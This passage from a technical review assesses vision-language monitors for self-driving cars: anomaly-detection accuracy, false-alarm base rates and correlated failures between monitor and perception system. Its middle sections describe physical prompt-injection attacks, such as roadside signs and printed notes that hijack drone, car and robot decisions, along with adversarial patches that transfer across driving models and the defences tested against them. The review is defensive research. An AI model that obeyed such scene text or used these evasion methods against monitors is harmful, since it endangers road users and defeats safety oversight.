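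There are two reasons to discount the small model's lead. Gemini 2.0 Flash drafted the labels and two people corrected them, so the small model learned the labelling habits on which the test was based, while the larger models had no such training. The training and test photographs also came from the same collection, which can make a large difference. Another group, whose work the next part describes, trained a model on some scenes and found that it was right 94% of the time on variations of those scenes, but only about 73% of the time on kinds of scene it had not trained on.

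The photographs also can't be used to measure how many misperceptions such a monitor would catch, because the labels cover only whether the scene is unusual, not whether a car's perception system got it wrong.

Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025) came closer to answering that question in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*. They collected 12 scenes in which real cars had failed. In one, the perception system mistook passing train wagons for buses, and in another it mistook red and yellow flags for traffic lights. A detector described each scene in words, and four language models judged the description.

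The researchers had put descriptions of the 12 anomalies into the detector's vocabulary, including "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights". That largely removed the hard part of the task, which was finding the anomaly. The test also had no normal scenes, so a program that always answered "anomaly" would have got everything right.

The models' confidence differed widely in the test. For the truck with traffic lights, two models gave 85%, one gave 60% and the largest gave 18%. For stop signs printed on the back of a truck, the figures ranged from 14% to 95%. An engineer could not reuse an alarm threshold set for one of these models on another.

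Monitors that use written rules have also been tested on real footage. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) estimate safety-relevant quantities from camera images and check them against formal rules about how they may change over time. On Waymo driving data, their error bounds held at the guaranteed rate. This type of monitor can check new rules without retraining, but someone still has to write them.

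### Predicting the action before seeing it

*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-stage monitor that judges what the car does in a scene, because an odd scene doesn't always call for an alarm. For example, nothing has gone wrong if a car drives normally past a billboard with a stop sign on it.

In stage one, a VLM receives a short piece of video that ends 2.5 seconds before the clip does, so that the outcome stays hidden. It answers what a driver should do: continue, slow, stop or wait. In stage two, the same model receives a plain sentence about how the car then moved, for example that it slowed from 45 mph to a complete stop. The monitor raises an alarm if the motion is not on the list for the expected action:

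| Expected action | Acceptable motion |
|---|---|
| Continue or slow | Continued, slowed |
| Stop | Stopped, waited |
| Wait | Waited |

Hiding the outcome keeps the model from treating whatever the car did as correct. In the billboard example, the model wrote that a real stop sign would never hang over a free-flowing highway, and predicted that the car would continue. The car stopped, so the monitor raised an alarm.

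Unsafe behaviour in rare scenes is hard to film, so the researchers generated their videos with Nvidia's Cosmos 3, a model that produces realistic footage from a description. They wrote 112 scenarios, each with a right and a wrong response, and based 42 on documented incidents, including some with fire hoses, floods and school buses. The main test used 235 clips from 15 families of scenarios. The researchers compared their method with the same VLM judging the whole video in one step.

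| | One step | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| Recall | 53.6% (59 of 110) | 77.3% (85 of 110) |
| Specificity | 92.8% (116 of 125) | 88.0% (110 of 125) |

The two-stage monitor halved the missed anomalies, from 51 to 25, and raised the false alarms from 9 to 15.

A second version hid the outcome of each clip, starting at a moment that people had marked by hand. It was right on 193 clips, compared with 195 for the first version. It caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for the billboard, but only 19 of 40 missed hazards, such as driving over a fire hose. Missed hazards are the deadlier type of mistake. A needless reaction has a visible cause, such as a sign or a screen, that the model can recognise as a mere image. To catch a missed hazard, the model has to recognise that something inconspicuous is dangerous, which the car itself failed to do.

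Nearly all the difficulty was in stage one. Once the model had an acceptable expectation, it compared the motion with it correctly on 180 of 181 clips. The table above fully determines the verdict, so a few lines of ordinary code could replace stage two. Turning the motion into a sentence did help the model, though. On a subset of 80 clips, accuracy was 68% when it received the table's rules with raw speeds and headings, and 84% when it received the sentence instead. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports a similar result for language models that check whether a driving model's stated reasoning matches its planned path. Their F1 score was 0.56 to 0.62 with bare coordinates, and 0.65 to 0.82 when they also received the path's position relative to the lane. False alarms remained common, and some unsafe paths matched the reasoning perfectly.

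The 83% figure is probably somewhat too high. Adejumo and colleagues tried more than 30 wordings on the same 235 clips before choosing the prompt's instruction to distinguish physical hazards from pictures of them. This instruction, which raised accuracy from 62% to 75% in the one-step version, is a kind of hand-written rule aimed at the type of anomaly in the test. Clips from the same family also tend to succeed or fail together, so the effective sample is much smaller than 235. In the version with hand-marked times, scenes with a mural caused 21 of the 42 errors.

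All the footage was synthetic, so performance on real roads is unknown. The monitor also checks an action only after the car has taken it. To prevent a mistake, it would have to compare the expected behavior with the car's planned path. The researchers propose this comparison but have not tested it.

### Forty-seven seconds or half a second

The two-stage monitor took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on an H200, a data-centre processor, and more than 110 seconds in the slowest tenth of cases. At 30 mph, a car travels about 630 metres in 47 seconds. Most of the delay comes from the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. Removing that reasoning lowered the one-step version's accuracy from 75% to 62%.

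In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, a study from the same New York University laboratory, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) ran a 7-billion-parameter VLM in about half a second on a high-end desktop graphics card. Without their optimisations, it took about 25 seconds. They limited the answer to a single word, such as "Anomaly" or "Normal". They tested the model on 224 practice clips for the hazard part of the UK driving theory test, using five frames from each five-second stretch.

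They also compared formats for storing the model. A compressed format uses fewer bits for each of the model's numbers, which saves memory and can save time.

| Format | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16 bits) | 77.3% | 53.3% | 59.8% | 0.485 |
| INT8 (8 bits) | 75.8% | 55.0% | 60.6% | 0.787 |
| NF4 (4 bits) | 10.6% | 90.0% | 68.7% | 0.436 |

With NF4, the monitor missed nine hazards in ten but had the highest accuracy of the three. It nearly always answered "normal", and it scored well because most of the judgements concerned normal driving. Always answering "normal" would have scored 73%. An engineer who checked only accuracy would have concluded that compression had improved the model. The NF4 version was a twentieth of a second faster than the uncompressed model.

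NF4 had looked like the best choice in an earlier test on still photographs of damaged roads, with 47% recall against 45% for INT8. Runwal and colleagues conclude that NF4 must not be used on video. A compressed monitor therefore needs its own recall test on the kind of input it will receive in the car.

Even without compression, the fast monitor wrongly flagged 47% of normal stretches. Speed is no longer the obstacle it was in 2023, since Brusnicki and colleagues' small model responds in under a tenth of a second, but there is not yet good evidence that the fast monitors can judge unfamiliar scenes well.

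### One true alarm in 1,550

All these tests contain far more anomalies than a road does. Suppose that one scene in 10,000 contains an anomaly that matters. If the monitor judges a scene every five seconds, that is one anomaly in 14 hours of driving. For the two-stage monitor, Bayes' formula gives

(0.773 × 0.0001) ÷ [(0.773 × 0.0001) + (0.120 × 0.9999)] ≈ 0.00064

or about one true alarm in 1,550. The same calculation for the other monitors gives:

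| Monitor | Recall | False-alarm rate | True alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adejumo and colleagues, two stages | 77.3% | 12.0% | 1 in 1,550 |
| Adejumo and colleagues, one step | 53.6% | 7.2% | 1 in 1,340 |
| Brusnicki and colleagues, small trained model | 90.8% | 3.2% | 1 in 350 |
| Ronecker and colleagues, GPT-4o | 33% | 3% | 1 in 910 |
| Runwal and colleagues, BF16 | 77.3% | 46.7% | 1 in 6,000 |

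The tests define an anomaly differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, although the one-step monitor did clearly worse on the 235 clips, its alarms are slightly more likely to be correct than the two-stage monitor's, because the false-alarm rate matters most at this base rate.

Runwal and colleagues set a target of at least 80% real alarms, and report that their monitor achieved 82.8% on the road-damage photographs. But 79% of those photographs showed damage, so flagging every one would have achieved 79%. If one scene in 10,000 were anomalous, a monitor with 90% recall would meet the target only if it raised a false alarm less than once in 44,000 normal scenes.

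Calibration can move a monitor to a better point on this scale. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets the alarm level from labelled examples that resemble the current scene, so that the monitor flags a chosen share of unsafe paths. In new CARLA scenarios, it flagged nearly 90% of unsafe cases with each of two VLMs, while the VLMs' own answers flagged about 5% and 39%. It also cut the false-alarm rate by 44 and 55 percentage points compared with a version that lacked one of its learned components. That version must therefore have flagged around half of all safe driving or more. The method's guarantee assumes independent examples, but successive video frames are not independent.

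Runwal and colleagues recommend that the car respond only after several alarms in a row, which is the easiest way to reduce false alarms. If the car waited for three alarms from the two-stage monitor, and the monitor's errors were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall from 12% to 0.17% and recall would fall to 46%. About one alarm in 38 would then be real. If the monitor instead made the same mistake every time it processed a given scene, the share of real alarms would stay at one in 1,550.

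The evidence suggests that the monitor tends to repeat its mistakes when it is run again. When Adejumo and colleagues ran stage one three times on each clip and took the majority answer, the monitor was right on 66 of 80 clips, compared with 68 for a single run. New clips from a moving car should help more, since a billboard becomes easier to recognise as the car approaches. But recording three five-second clips takes 15 seconds, and the model can't start on the last one until then.

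Using a different monitor to check the first one's alarms may work better. If Sinha and colleagues' fast test (95% recall, 5% false alarms) passed its alarms to their slow model (89% recall, 10% false alarms), and the errors were independent, about one alarm in 60 would be real. This estimate is optimistic because the fast test's figures assume perfect lists of objects and the slow model's figures come from the air-taxi descriptions.

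The other way to tolerate false alarms is to make the response to each one mild. Sinha and colleagues' vehicle only slows and keeps its options open until the second answer arrives. At the two-stage monitor's false-alarm rate, a car would have a false alarm every 42 seconds. Even easing off the accelerator that often would be tiresome and might provoke the drivers behind, and asking a remote operator each time would be impractical. Holding back from accelerating, or getting the brakes ready, would be tolerable.

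Mild responses also suit some alarms better than others. If the monitor flags a possible missed hazard, slowing down is a reasonable precaution, but the monitor caught fewer than half of the missed hazards. It was much better at spotting needless braking, where the useful response is to cancel the braking. If that alarm is false, the car drives through a real stop sign. A cautious designer would let the monitor soften the braking while the car checks again, but not cancel it.

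## Signs with written instructions and images that mislead the monitor too

The VLM monitors in the last section judged odd scenes, but nobody was trying to influence them. If a monitor uses the same image as the perception system, anything an attacker puts in front of the car's camera reaches both. Unlike older monitors, a VLM can also read, which lets an attacker try to influence it with a sentence on a roadside poster.

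Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe such a model as three connected parts:

answer = *L*(*V*(image), *T*(question))

The image encoder *V* turns the picture into lists of numbers, and *T* does the same for the engineer's question. The language model *L* combines the two and writes the answer. Words in the picture and words in the question reach *L* in much the same form, and nothing reliably marks which of them came from the engineer. Written instructions exploit this, while adversarial patterns, which contain no words, mostly work by distorting the output of *V*.

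### Signs that a model follows

Researchers at UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins developed CHAI (command hijacking against embodied AI), an attack on AI that controls a physical machine. People had previously understood attacks by hidden instruction as a purely digital problem, according to UC Santa Cruz (2026). The researchers put signs into scenes for three simulated or recorded tasks and one real robot car. In the three tasks, a drone had to choose the safer of two roofs for an emergency landing, a driving system had to choose an action from six camera views, and a second drone had to find a particular police car.

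The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows are for pictures that were not used to design the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Choosing a driving action | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Finding the police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
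| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robot car, sign beside the obstacle | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

Without a sign, InternVL2.5, a smaller open model, already chose the attacker's driving action in a third of the pictures, and the sign raised that share by only 18 percentage points. When GPT-4o's answers steered the drone throughout a simulated flight, the sign diverted it to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs.

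The police-car task is the most like a monitor of these tasks, because an ordinary detector proposes cars and the VLM checks whether each one fits the description. With the sign in view and GPT-4o as the VLM, the check accepted the wrong car nine times out of ten.

For the robot car, the sign's placement made no consistent difference. Burbano and colleagues show examples in which signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English all changed the driving decision, but they give no success rates by language. If the effect holds across languages, an attacker could use a sign that most passers-by can't read and so wouldn't report.

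The attacker in these tests had several advantages, including knowing the question that the system puts to its model and being able to test signs on that model beforehand. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker with fewer advantages, who did not know the user's question and could not query the deployed system. On a small ground vehicle with a camera, six models still followed the attacker's text in 80% to 98% of navigation tests. The researchers counted a success whenever the attacker's chosen word appeared in the answer, so an answer that quoted the sign to reject it would also count. This probably inflates their results more for open questions than for navigation, where the model had to pick from a short list of actions.

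Size and distance limited the attack much more. In an outdoor simulator, GPT-4o followed the text 92% of the time when the object carrying it filled 13% of the picture, but only 8% of the time when it filled 3%. On the real vehicle, the rate for GPT-4o fell from 93% at one metre to 36% at five. A car at 30 mph covers five metres in under 0.4 seconds, so a sheet of paper would be a poor way to attack moving traffic, though a billboard would be legible from much farther away.

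### Better readers, easier targets

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, tested 12 models, some newer than GPT-4o (2024), on more than 200 photographs taken with smart glasses. The attacks' success rates were lower and varied widely. At one metre, printed text misled Claude Haiku 4.5 in 12% of tests, Gemini 3 Flash in 41% and the large open model Qwen3-VL-235B in 67%.

In one task, the wearer asks whether the way ahead is safe, which resembles a monitor's job. The text was meant to make the model overlook a hazard such as stairs. It worked more than 60% of the time on seven of the 12 models, including every time on two of them, and never worked on two others. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the unsafe answer in 88% of cases. Its successor, Gemini 3 Flash, never did, but it gave wrong directions in 54% of cases when the text was about an exit. The published percentages are consistent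 with about 26 pictures per task, so small differences between models mean little.

Within a model family, the larger version was usually easier to mislead. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL followed the text in 7% of tests at one metre, while the version ten times its size did so in 26%. A likely reason is that larger models read better. Ling and colleagues suspect that one small Claude model resisted their attack because it was worse at reading text in pictures, and Burbano and colleagues say the signs worked better against GPT-4o because it reads better. Resistance that comes from poor reading would disappear as models improve, unless developers also train them to report text in a scene rather than follow it.

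In one robot-car test, GPT-4o noted the obstacle and the risk of a collision in its written reasoning, but still told the car to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe. A monitor that only identified what was ahead, and left the decision to ordinary code, would have stopped the car. The smart-glasses results show the limit of this design, since an attacker can instead write text that distorts the model's description of the scene.

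### Asking the same model twice

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested a checker that receives the same image as the planner. Three models planned how a robot arm should sort fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets, while a printed note on the table was meant to change the plan. In one defence, the same model was called again with the image, the operator's original command and the proposed plan, and judged whether the plan followed the command.

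| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Tell the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second call checks the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Cover all text before the model gets the picture | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second call removed 85% to 100% of the successful attacks, even though it used the same model and the note was still in the picture. A monitor can therefore catch attacks when it sees the same image as the model it checks.

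But the second call's task was easier than a monitor's would be in traffic. The operator's command named the right basket or gave the sorting rule, so the checker could compare the plan with a trusted text. A car's passenger gives only a destination, so the monitor would have no trusted command to stop for the woman on the crossing. Most of the remaining failures came from a few kinds of note, and an attacker who knew about the check would choose those. Samarakoon and colleagues did not adapt their notes to any of the defences.

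Covering all text worked perfectly in this test, where the task required no reading, but a car that covered all text would miss speed limits, detour signs and the words on a school bus. Li and colleagues therefore built a more selective filter. It finds the text in a picture, has a language model score how likely each piece is to be a malicious instruction, and blurs the pieces with high scores. When the models were asked whether the way ahead was safe, the filter cut the attack's success from 88% to 8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 62% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4. The scoring model also receives the attacker's words, so an adaptive attacker could tailor the text to fool it too. Li and colleagues describe the filter as a prototype and leave testing it against more varied attacks to later work.

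### Patterns that work on more than one model

To make an adversarial pattern, an attacker searches for an arrangement of colours that pushes the image encoder's numbers towards those of a different scene. The pattern contains no message to filter out. If another model's encoder learned from similar data in a similar way, the same pattern may push its numbers in a similar direction. This effect, called transfer, lets an attacker design a pattern on a public model and use it against a car whose software is secret.

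Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, measured how well adversarial patches transfer between three driving models in the CARLA simulator. In the pedestrian scene, a patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the model recommend driving on towards a pedestrian. In the highway scene, a patch on a billboard was meant to make it steer towards a barrier. The rates below are for the pedestrian scene first, then the highway scene.

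| Patch designed for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76%, 78% | 58%, 62% | 62%, 65% |
| OmniDrive | 62%, 64% | 84%, 86% | 69%, 71% |
| LeapVAD | 65%, 68% | 72%, 74% | 72%, 74% |

Patches designed for one model succeeded on another 58% to 74% of the time. Each result in the tables is based on five simulated drives per scene. The tables don't show how often the models recommended the unsafe action without a patch, so they might have given some of these wrong answers anyway.

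Fernandez and colleagues attribute 77% to 82% of the weakness to the image encoder. They conclude that models with encoders from the CLIP family, a widely reused design trained on pictures and captions, share more of it, and that OmniDrive is partly isolated by its different encoder. The first conclusion is plausible, but the raw rates give little support to the second. The patch designed for LeapVAD worked better on OmniDrive than on Dolphins, whose encoder is more closely related, and about as well on OmniDrive as on LeapVAD itself. The paper's formula divides a patch's success on the new model by its success on the model it was designed for, which gives about 1.0 here, but the paper prints 0.85 and 0.87. With the correct ratios, OmniDrive is the most exposed of the three to patches from other models. Its encoder is also related to CLIP, so the experiment included no unrelated encoder for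 comparison.

Combining the answers of several models lowered the attack's success rate by 8 to 15 percentage points, but it remained at 58% to 64%. A monitor built on a second driving VLM would therefore often fail when the first one does.

Repeated checks don't solve the problem either. In a frame-by-frame count for the pedestrian scene, transferred patches changed the answer in 65% to 79% of frames. The last section discussed requiring three alarms in a row to reduce false alarms. If each frame had an independent 65% chance of being misread, that rule would also suppress most true alarms, because only about 4% of three-frame runs would have no misread frames.

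*Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) covers such attacks on driving models whose internals the attacker can't inspect.

### Altered signs that a VLM still reads

The same laboratory at Clemson University also produced some of the best evidence in favour of VLMs. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) trained six VLMs to read German traffic signs, then tested them on signs with adversarial shadows. Two conventional networks fell from about 95% accuracy on normal signs to 56% and 23% on shadowed ones. When each VLM handled three driving tasks at once, the VLMs were 79% to 91% accurate on shadowed signs, 8 to 15 points lower than on normal signs.

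Suppose one of these VLMs is used as a monitor that raises an alarm whenever its reading differs from the conventional network's. The better conventional network misread 44% of the shadowed signs, and the best VLM misread 9%. Even if all the VLM's mistakes matched the network's, the monitor would catch 80% of the network's errors. With the weakest VLM, which misread 21%, it would catch at least 53%. The false alarm rate on normal signs could not exceed the VLM's error rate on them, about 1% for the best model and 10% for the weakest.

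Because this arrangement reads the sign a second time instead of checking plausibility, it could also catch errors that seem plausible. But it needs a VLM that can recognize the signs. Before the extra training, the six models identified between 1% and 31% of them correctly. The best of the six took 0.08 seconds per image on a data-centre processor.

The attack's designers built it to fool conventional networks, and MohajerAnsari and colleagues did not adapt it to the VLMs. This reconciles their result with that of Fernandez and colleagues, who designed their patches to target a VLM. A VLM seems to be a useful check on a conventional detector when the attacker targets only the detector. Neither study tested a sign designed to fool both at once, which an attacker who knew about this monitor would need.

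A car can get some of the benefit without running a VLM on board. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) had a VLM describe each type of sign in words and trained small networks to match their image features to those descriptions. One network's accuracy on shadowed German signs rose from 61% to 74%. Gains against printed patches on the same collection were smaller, at 2 to 5 points. The researchers had again designed the attacks against other, fixed networks. This training makes the perception system more robust, but the car still has no second system to check its reading of a sign.

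Recognising that somebody has tampered with a picture is a different task from reading the sign correctly. In *Don't Lag, RAG*, Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues (2025) asked VLMs whether a picture contained an adversarial patch. Half the pictures in a set of 400 everyday pictures had a patch, so guessing would score 50%. Gemini 2.0 scored between 53% and 63% on this set without examples, and between 91% and 99% with four examples of similar patches from a database.

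The method therefore depends on its database containing something like the attack. One of the two kinds of patch in the test was also in the database, so the higher figures measure how well the method recognises known attacks. A strip of black tape on a speed limit sign looks nothing like these brightly patterned patches, so the method may miss it.

### What to give the monitor

A designer can reduce the overlap by giving the monitor something other than the camera image. Each alternative blocks some attacks but also discards some of the information the monitor needs.

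| What the monitor receives | Attacks that still reach it | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| The same image | Written instructions, patterns that transfer | Nothing that the camera recorded |
| Lidar or radar data | False laser reflections, objects with misleading shapes | Print, colour, the state of a traffic light |
| Labels from a fixed list | Anything that fools the labelling network | Anything the list has no word for |
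| A free description that includes the text on signs | Anything that fools the describing model, and written instructions | Much of the layout and appearance |
| A map and the car's position | A false position, tampering with the map data | Everything temporary |

Lidar would have been enough to stop the robot car, because a solid obstacle stood directly in front of it and printed text can't change the time a laser pulse takes to return. To defeat the lidar, an attacker would have to interfere with the laser measurements or build an object that the lidar software misjudges. Burbano and colleagues list both among known attacks. But lidar could not have helped the drone find the police car, because only the markings distinguished it. Lidar can't detect a traffic light's colour either. Pavlitska and colleagues note that traffic-light detection usually combines several kinds of data, but the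 colour has to come from a camera or from a signal sent by the light.

Text summaries differ in how much of the attacker's writing they pass on. If a detector can output only labels such as "sign" and "pedestrian", the language model receives the word "sign" but not the instruction written on it. A summary that also transcribes the sign passes the instruction on. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tests this second case by adding the attacker's words to the list of observations that a robot's language model receives. The model can follow those words as an instruction even though the operator's task is unchanged. The paper treats its success rates as an upper bound, because a real camera would misread some of the text.

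Even the strict list contains every mistake made by the network that generates it. If a patch causes that network to miss a pedestrian, the list will describe the road as empty.

A map would still expose McAfee's taped sign, but it can't help with a pedestrian on the crossing or a light that has just turned red. None of the experiments above gave a monitor a map, so we can only infer from how maps work that one would protect against these attacks.

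Road crews are the hardest case for any design that ignores writing. Burbano and colleagues point to videos of self-driving cars struggling with workers who use signs to direct traffic. A monitor has to account for such signs, but it can't verify that the person holding one has authority. One compromise would let text in the scene make the car more cautious but never less. A sign could then slow or stop the car, but a sign telling it to move would need support from lidar, a map or the traffic signals. Under that rule, the robot car's sign would have had no effect. An attacker could still stop cars with a printed sheet, much as the man in Denver does with traffic cones.

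## Whether monitor and perception system fail together

Even without an attacker, a monitor can miss a perception error because the same scene causes both systems to fail. If each is wrong on 1% of scenes and they fail independently, both will be wrong on one scene in 10,000. Software engineers relied on similar arithmetic decades before driverless cars. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs in Gothenburg and turned the lights red when their outputs differed.

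### Twenty-seven programs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work. Each program calculated from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. After each had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million new cases. They counted a program as failing a case if any of its 241 results differed from those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

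Six of the programs never failed, the average one failed on 0.07% of cases, and the worst failed on just under 1%. If they had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases, but they did so on 1,255. Three or more would have failed together about once in two million cases, but they did so on 704 of the million.

For example, program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 cases. Program 20, from California, failed on all of them too, although it was right on 99.9% of cases overall. If an engineer had used program 20 to monitor program 8, the monitor would have been wrong whenever program 8 was.

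About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Some programmers, for example, tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that the programmers were students on a class project, that the task was small, and that the testing and development methods were inadequate. They also cited their own later study, in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA studies that had published failure rates, and that the later UCLA study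 had counted identical faults without testing for independence. Different faults can still make two programs fail on the same input. The critics had also used students, and a program by a participant with more than ten years' professional experience failed on some of the same inputs as one by a student with no such experience. A NASA study of 20 programs, conducted by a team that included one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

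Knight and Leveson's reply is convincing on independence, but one objection matters for monitors. A critic argued that several programs produce a wrong result only if their errors are similar, since otherwise the disagreement is visible. Knight and Leveson answered that a system with no agreed output has also failed. But a car that slows down because two components disagree is much safer than one that drives on, so counting joint failures can exaggerate the danger when the monitor compares two readings. The count doesn't exaggerate the danger for a plausibility check, which misses an error whenever it accepts a wrong reading.

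Extra programs still helped on average in the experiment. A majority vote of three failed on 0.004% of cases on average, about a seventeenth of the rate for one program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0001%. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) adds that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

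### Why hard scenes matter more than average accuracy

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already proposed an explanation: some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the chance that a program, drawn at random from all those people might write for the task, fails on a given input. For any one input, two such programs fail independently. Over all inputs, however,

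P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. The first term on the right is the answer under independence. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that a perception system and a monitor each fail on 90% of the hardest 1% of scenes and on 0.1% of the rest. Each then fails about 1% of the time:

E[θ] = 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.01

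E[θ²] = 0.01 × 0.9² + 0.99 × 0.001² ≈ 0.0081

The monitor and the perception system both fail on 0.81% of scenes, about 80 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. If the monitor misses the perception error whenever both fail, it catches only 19% of perception errors, even though it is right about 99% of all scenes.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to components built by different methods, which may find different inputs hard. With θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub> for the two methods,

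P(both fail) = E[θ<sub>A</sub>] × E[θ<sub>B</sub>] + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both components, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. The table uses the failure rates from the example and varies only how many of the hard scenes the two components share.

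| Hard scenes shared | Both fail | Monitor's recall |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.81% | 19% |
| Half | 0.41% | 59% |
| A tenth | 0.083% | 92% |
| A hundredth (same as independence) | 0.01% | 99% |
| None | 0.002% | 99.8% |

A designer therefore gains a great deal by choosing a monitor whose weaknesses differ from the perception system's, even if some overlap remains. This can justify using a slightly less accurate monitor, though Littlewood and colleagues warn that a method can be so much worse that the added difference doesn't make up for it.

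Negative covariance is possible, but engineers can't assume it. The review by Littlewood and colleagues reports that the 27 programs gave a positive covariance when the two universities counted as two methods. A negative value came from a different experiment, in which researchers had planted the errors, a case the review calls rather contrived. It generally advises measuring the dependence.

### Correlated errors in neural networks

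*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) reports such measurements on pairs of small vision networks, with variations in the training images, the network's design and its random starting values. The images were handwritten letters and tiny photographs of animals and machines, so the results only suggest what might happen on a road.

Only training the two networks on separate pictures substantially reduced the correlation between their errors, from 0.71 to about 0.58 for letters and from about 0.74 to about 0.65 for photographs. Even when the networks also differed in design and starting values, one network misread about 62% of the letters that the other misread.

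The networks' errors coincided almost perfectly on the images they classified most confidently, and much less on those where they were unsure. Mislabelled test images may explain part of this, since two networks that both classify such an image correctly would both be counted as wrong. If the pattern is real, a monitor would tend to miss confident errors, which a confidence threshold also misses.

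Gottschalk and colleagues could remove the correlation between networks' errors by training the networks to err differently, but this made them less accurate. They got better results by giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit, to imitate different sensors, though the networks still erred together more often than they would if their errors were independent.

There is far more data on language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. The figures were 42% and 13% for a separate set of 349 models, which answered questions with more options. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did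 accurate models from different companies.

Later work found the same tendency on other tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

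None of these figures measures the recall of a VLM that monitors a camera network. The 60% and 87% cover only questions the models got wrong, so they measure how similar the wrong answers are, not how often models fail together. The tasks also used only text. Language models learn from much the same writing, whereas an object detector usually learns a narrower task from images that people have labeled with boxes. A detector and a VLM should therefore share fewer errors than two language models do. But if they receive the same camera image, glare or a half-hidden pedestrian may be hard for both.

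The language-model results apply more directly when the driving system is itself built on a language model, or when several VLMs vote on an alarm. Kim and colleagues had models grade one another and found that each overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. A VLM monitor could accept a driving model's mistake for the same reason. Adding vision to a model may not change how it reasons. One of Meta's vision-language models and a related text-only model gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

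Comparable figures for driving are hard to find. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) includes the rate at which a car's driving decisions fail once perception has failed. That rate is an assumed input to the model, for example one in 1,000, compared with one in a million when perception works. Such a model can be used to test how much the dependence between the two failures matters, but not to measure how strong it is.

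### Cameras on one side, radar and lidar on the other

Mobileye tries to reduce dependence by separating the sensors. Many self-driving cars merge camera, radar and lidar data into one picture of the surroundings. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes building two complete systems, one that can drive on cameras alone and one that can drive on radar and lidar alone, and then combining them in one car. Each system can monitor the other, even for errors that look plausible.

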